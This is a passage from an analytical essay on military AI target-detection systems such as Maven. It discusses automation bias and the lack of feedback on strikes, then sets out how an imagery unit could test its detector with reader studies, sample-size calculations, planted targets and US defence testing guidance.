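The sources can also share an error. In the war with Iran, an American missile strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people. Albergotti's sources, most of them unnamed, blame human analysts who missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, along with public information about the school. Reviewers who relied on outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. If this account is right, software that compares old and new images might have prevented the strike. But the account may be incomplete, because two weeks later, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), the Pentagon was still investigating whether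 Maven had played a role.

Critics of current practice worry most about pace. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The civilian evidence is consistent with this concern but doesn't prove it. Radiologists who used AI to find blood clots in the lungs rejected fewer of its findings as their workload grew, though this may be because they had learned that it was usually right.

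The stronger argument for pessimism is missing feedback. Users of Maven Smart System can watch a strike through drones and other sensors, but they can't tell from a picture of a burning vehicle who was inside. After the 2019 attack in Syria, the Pentagon opened a second review and never released the results. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there, and that the number of strikes in which Maven helped is still classified. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the software contributed to the increase.

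Training and context will probably make analysts better than most civilians at rejecting a wrong mark, if they have time to use both. There is much less reason to think that training and context keep analysts from overlooking unmarked targets. The West Point survey did not test for this, other sources help only if they draw attention to the right place, and analysts learn little from experience when nobody tells them what they missed.

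## How an imagery unit could test its own detector

A unit's ordinary records can't show whether its detector helps, because nobody writes down a target that both the analyst and the machine missed. To find out, the unit needs images whose contents it already knows. It can use them first in a reader study, in which analysts search the images with and without the detector. Later it can plant targets in the normal workload to see whether the result holds. The examples below assume a unit of 12 analysts who search satellite images for missile launchers. Such a unit could measure the detector's effect on the group fairly well, but not on each analyst.

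### Defining a target and an error

The unit first has to decide what counts as a target. If commanders need to know about real launchers, reporting an inflatable one is a false alarm, though the unit should count such errors separately to learn how well decoys work. It should also cut the images into tiles of equal size. Each tile then gets one verdict, as each bag does in baggage screening, and the unit can measure specificity as the share of tiles without targets that are correctly cleared.

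If a tile contains a launcher under a net and the analyst reports only a fuel truck beside it, the analyst has missed the launcher. The unit therefore needs a rule for when a mark is close enough to count as finding the target, for instance that the centre of the mark must fall inside the target's outline. The FDA lists several such rules in its guidance on detection software and advises manufacturers to choose one before the study starts. Otherwise they could pick whichever rule gave their detector the best results.

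For each tile, the analyst should first decide whether to report a target and then rate the likelihood that one is present, perhaps from 1 to 100. The unit can then calculate sensitivity and specificity from the decisions and plot an ROC curve from the ratings.

### Establishing the truth without the detector

The most certain way to know what a test image contains is for friendly forces to park launchers at recorded positions, some under nets, and photograph them from above. But their vehicles and nets may not look like the enemy's. Archive images of real targets are more realistic, and senior analysts can determine what they contain from later images, other sensors and reports from the ground. Those analysts should not take the test. Tiles labelled empty also need evidence that they are empty, because otherwise the test will count a false alarm against an analyst who spots a launcher nobody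 knew about.

A unit that tests its detector only on targets that someone has struck or revisited can overestimate the share of targets the detector finds. Suppose a region contains 200 launchers and the detector marks 120 of them, or 60%. The armed forces strike or revisit 80% of the marked launchers but only 20% of the others, which they learn about from other sources. They confirm 96 marked launchers and 16 unmarked ones, so the detector seems to have marked 86%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. The unit can correct for it by checking a random sample of the places the detector left unmarked, but most of those places will be empty, so finding even a few missed targets could take many checks.

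A detector will also look too good if its developers trained it on the test images. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, addresses this with an independent test set that shares no items with the developers' data and that developers never see. This may not be strict enough for satellite images, because two images of an airfield taken a day apart are different items but can show the same aircraft in the same parking spaces. The unit should test on images of places that are not in the developers' data.

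Reusing a test set can gradually have the same effect, because developers may tune the next version to whatever the last one got wrong. The safeguards the FDA recommends include a small, fixed limit on how many times each case can be used, a log of every access, and a "firewall" that lets developers see only summary results.

Choosing how many machine errors to include is harder. The FDA advises against adding cases to a test set based on how the device performed on them, which would distort the overall result. But if the unit picks target images at random, a good detector will leave few targets unmarked, and those are the images on which analysts are most likely to do worse with the detector than without it. The unit could add some images with unmarked targets and, when calculating the overall result, weight them by how often they occur in normal work. If it adds too many, the detector will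 seem less reliable to analysts during the test than it is at work.

### Four arrangements, two of them nearly free

The unit should compare one analyst alone, two analysts, the machine alone, and one analyst with the machine. Only the first and last of these need much of the analysts' time.

To test the machine alone, the unit runs the detector on every tile with the threshold and filters it would use in practice. The filters matter because one in the Missouri experiment discarded a missile site that the network had found. To estimate what two analysts would find, the unit can pair readings that analysts made alone and count a tile as positive if either analyst reported a target. If the unit normally settles disagreements by discussion, each pair should also discuss the tiles they disagreed on.

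For the other two arrangements, every analyst should work both with and without the detector, on different images.

| | Image set A | Image set B |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts 1–6 | Alone | With the detector |
| Analysts 7–12 | With the detector | Alone |

No analyst sees an image twice, so analysts can't rely on memory. Six analysts read each set alone and six read it with the detector, so neither method is tested on easier images. Half of each group should start with the detector and half without it, to cancel the effects of practice and fatigue. Reading 400 target tiles and 400 empty ones at a minute per tile would take each analyst about 13 hours.

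The FDA also describes a version in which every reader judges all the images twice, once with the device and once without, at least four weeks apart. This gives more precise results from the same images but doubles the reading.

If the unit plans to show marks only after a first reading, it can record the analyst's decisions before and after seeing them in one sitting, as Freer and Ulissey did. To discourage a careless first search, the FDA suggests withholding the marks on a random share of cases and telling the reader they are withheld only after the first decision. The reader then has a reason to search carefully, because the first reading might be the only one.

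Before the test, analysts should practise with the detector on other images until they know how it tends to behave. They should not know how many of the test tiles contain targets. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* lists keeping readers unaware of prevalence among the uncontroversial features of a good reader study.

### Separating the machine's successes from its errors

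The overall result can hide a gain on some tiles and a loss on others, so the unit should group the tiles by what the detector did.

| What the detector did | What to compare, with and without its marks |
|---|---|
| Marked the target | How many more targets analysts find |
| Left a target tile unmarked | How many more targets they miss |
| Marked only the wrong place in a target tile | Whether the mark draws them away from the target |
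| Marked an empty tile | How many more false alarms they raise |
| Left an empty tile unmarked | How many fewer false alarms they raise |

The detector has to run on the tiles that analysts read alone, with its marks hidden from them, so that the unit can sort those readings into the same rows. The unit can also use the gain in the first row and the loss on targets without a correct mark to calculate its own break-even share of correctly marked targets, below which the detector does more harm than good.

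If the detector marks 80% of 400 targets, only 80 target tiles will lack a correct mark. The result for those tiles will be much less certain than the overall result, but it may matter most if the enemy changes its camouflage.

### Why both analysts and images are samples

Researchers normally test medical imaging aids with a multi-reader, multi-case design, in which several readers each judge many cases. Gallas (2022) explains in an FDA tutorial, *Reader Study Designs and Analysis*, that the analysis accounts for variation among both readers and cases, so the results apply to other readers and cases of the same kind.

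A unit that treated only the images as a sample would learn how these particular analysts perform on new images. If it treated only the analysts as a sample, it would learn how other analysts would perform on these particular images. It usually wants to know how its future analysts will do on future images, so it has to allow for luck in both. When every analyst reads every image both ways, the uncertainty in the average gain is roughly

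variance of the gain = A/R + I/N + E/(R × N)

where R is the number of analysts and N the number of target images. A measures how much the true gain differs between analysts, I measures how much it differs between images, and E covers everything else, such as momentary lapses. More images shrink the second and third terms but leave the first unchanged.

If the true gain varies between analysts with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, a test with four analysts would give a 95% confidence interval for the average gain that extends about 9.5 points either way, however many images they read. With 12 analysts, it would extend about 3.8 points, and the unit would detect a true average gain of 5 points about three times in four at best. Someone who counted every reading as independent would report a much narrower interval and could mistake the talent of a few analysts for a benefit of the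 detector.

*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* recommends at least four readers, and preferably more, if the results are meant to apply to readers outside the study. A recent Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, used 17 radiologists of varying seniority and 500 cases, half of them malignant.

A small unit could reasonably treat its 12 analysts as fixed rather than as a sample, because they are the only people who will use the detector. This would make the interval narrower, but the result would apply only to those 12 and would become less useful as the unit's staff changed.

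### How many target images?

Suppose analysts find 80% of targets alone and the unit wants to be able to detect a rise to 85%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If it uses separate images for the two conditions, each condition needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket adds the random variation of a single hit or miss in each condition. Because the difference is squared, detecting a rise half as large would take about four times as many images. The formula assumes that the 900 results are independent and leaves out differences between analysts.

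Testing two conditions with separate images would take 1,800 target images, more than many units could confirm. Using the same images in both conditions at least halves that number. It can reduce it much further, because targets that an analyst finds both times, or misses both times, add nothing to the uncertainty about the difference between the conditions. The size of the reduction depends on how often the analyst finds a target in one condition but misses it in the other.

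| Found only with the detector | Found only without it | Total disagreement | Target images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 312 |
| 10% | 5% | 15% | 469 |
| 12.5% | 7.5% | 20% | 626 |
| 17% | 12% | 29% | 908 |

The last row shows the result if the two readings were unrelated. The British film readers changed their decision on about 28% of cases, so the more optimistic rows may be unrealistic, although the 28% includes cases without cancer.

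Adding analysts cannot fully substitute for adding images. If 12 analysts read the same 75 target images, they produce 900 readings, but they will often miss the same launchers. If the correlation between their results is 0.3, then for estimating sensitivity in one condition, the 900 readings are equivalent to only 900/(1 + 11 × 0.3), or about 209, independent ones. Some of this loss cancels out when the unit compares results on the same images with and without the detector. A pilot with about 100 images would give the unit rough estimates of these quantities before it committed to a full test.

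### Planting targets in the normal workload

Analysts in a reader study know they are being tested and see targets far more often than usual. To learn how they perform in routine work, the unit can plant targets in their images, as airports do. An analyst who views 400 images a week, 2% of them with a planted target, would see eight planted targets a week. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, a screener's score reached a reliability of 0.7 after 125 projected threats on average, and 0.8 after 214. At eight a week, the analyst would take about 16 weeks to reach the first number and 27 to reach the second.

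These figures may not carry over, because reliability depends on how much people's hit rates differ as well as on how many targets they see. Suppose the average analyst finds 70% of planted targets. If analysts' true hit rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, reaching a reliability of 0.7 takes about 75 planted targets, or nine weeks. If the standard deviation is 3 points, it takes about 540 targets, or well over a year.

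Analysts' work also varies more than screeners' does. One analyst may watch open desert while another watches forest, so differences between their scores would partly reflect the terrain. Conditions may also change over 16 weeks, for example if snow melts or the enemy changes its camouflage nets.

A small unit can't easily estimate the reliability for itself either. The airport had between 403 and 500 screeners in each half-year. A unit with 12 analysts could easily get an estimate anywhere from about zero to 0.9 when the true reliability is 0.7.

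Results for the whole group come faster, because twelve analysts would together meet 96 planted targets a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 75%, the unit would need about 1,090 planted targets before the change and as many after it, which would take about 11 weeks for each period. The software should insert each target before the detector processes the image, so that the unit can track the hit rates for marked and unmarked targets separately.

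Short, regular tests on stored images are a safer alternative, although analysts would know that they were being tested. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, readers at two sites judged 18 chest X-rays at each of ten points over three months, and researchers tracked how often they agreed with the AI to look for automation bias. An imagery unit that knows what its test images contain should instead track how often analysts agree with the detector's errors, because rising overall agreement would not prove that they had stopped checking.

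### Keeping planted targets out of real reports

A projected bomb does little harm at an airport because the system identifies it as fake as soon as the screener reports it. A false launcher in an intelligence report could appear on a shared map, divert a drone, or reach a commander who is choosing targets. The software should stop the report before it leaves the analyst's workstation, reveal the planted target, and show the original image. The analyst should recheck that image, as airport screeners do, because the planted target may have covered a real one or drawn attention away from it.

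Someone outside the reporting chain should keep a list of every altered image and have the authority to withdraw any released report based on one. The unit should keep altered images out of its archive, where another analyst or a developer could take them for real ones. It should not plant targets in live video that supports troops or a strike, because there may be no time to correct a mistake.

Even with these precautions, an analyst who knows that most targets are planted may treat a real launcher less urgently. If 2% of images contain a planted target and 0.5% contain a real one, four out of five targets the analyst sees are fake. The instant message helps, because the analyst can report a target first and find out a moment later whether it was planted.

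Planted targets also have to look real. A planted launcher may have a shadow that points the wrong way, edges sharper than the ground around it, or no tracks leading to it. To check for this, the unit could mix planted targets with confirmed real ones and ask analysts from another unit to pick out the fakes. If they are right only about half the time, the fakes are realistic enough for testing analysts. The fakes may still be unusually easy or hard for the detector to pick up, so the unit should also check whether the detector marks planted and real targets equally often. Parking a few friendly vehicles in the area would avoid both problems and serve the same purpose as an airport's covert tests, but there would be too few vehicles to score individual analysts.

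### What American defence guidance requires

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists human-AI teaming among the shortcomings in Air Force testing. The Department of Defense addressed it in its 2024 manual, which requires test plans to include a strategy for evaluating how people and machines work together. Testers must also examine whether users can predict what the system will do and react when it does something unexpected. Each programme needs a plan for monitoring the system and for deciding when changes in its design or surroundings call for new tests.

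The manual sets no minimum number of operators or images, and it does not require a comparison between operators with the system and operators without it, so a test team could apparently comply without ever switching the detector off. American rules for medical image analysers do require the manufacturer to show that the device improves readers' performance. The difference is partly understandable, because the manual also covers autonomous weapons and other systems that have no unaided human equivalent. But the comparison is possible for an imagery detector, and an imagery unit should ask for it. The manual also excludes generative AI for now, so it doesn't cover language models that summarise detections.

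Two later Department of Defense guidebooks, both published in 2025, cover testing during development. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* says that test teams should examine human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust", among other areas, early to avoid costly redesign. The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* covers systems that remove the operator or greatly reduce the operator's role, for which the machine-alone result matters most.

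According to the first guidebook, frequent changes to AI systems also make it hard to generalise from any one test. A new version of the detector may miss different targets from the old one, and analysts may keep trusting it where the old one was reliable. The unit should therefore repeat at least a small reader study, with fresh images, after each major update.
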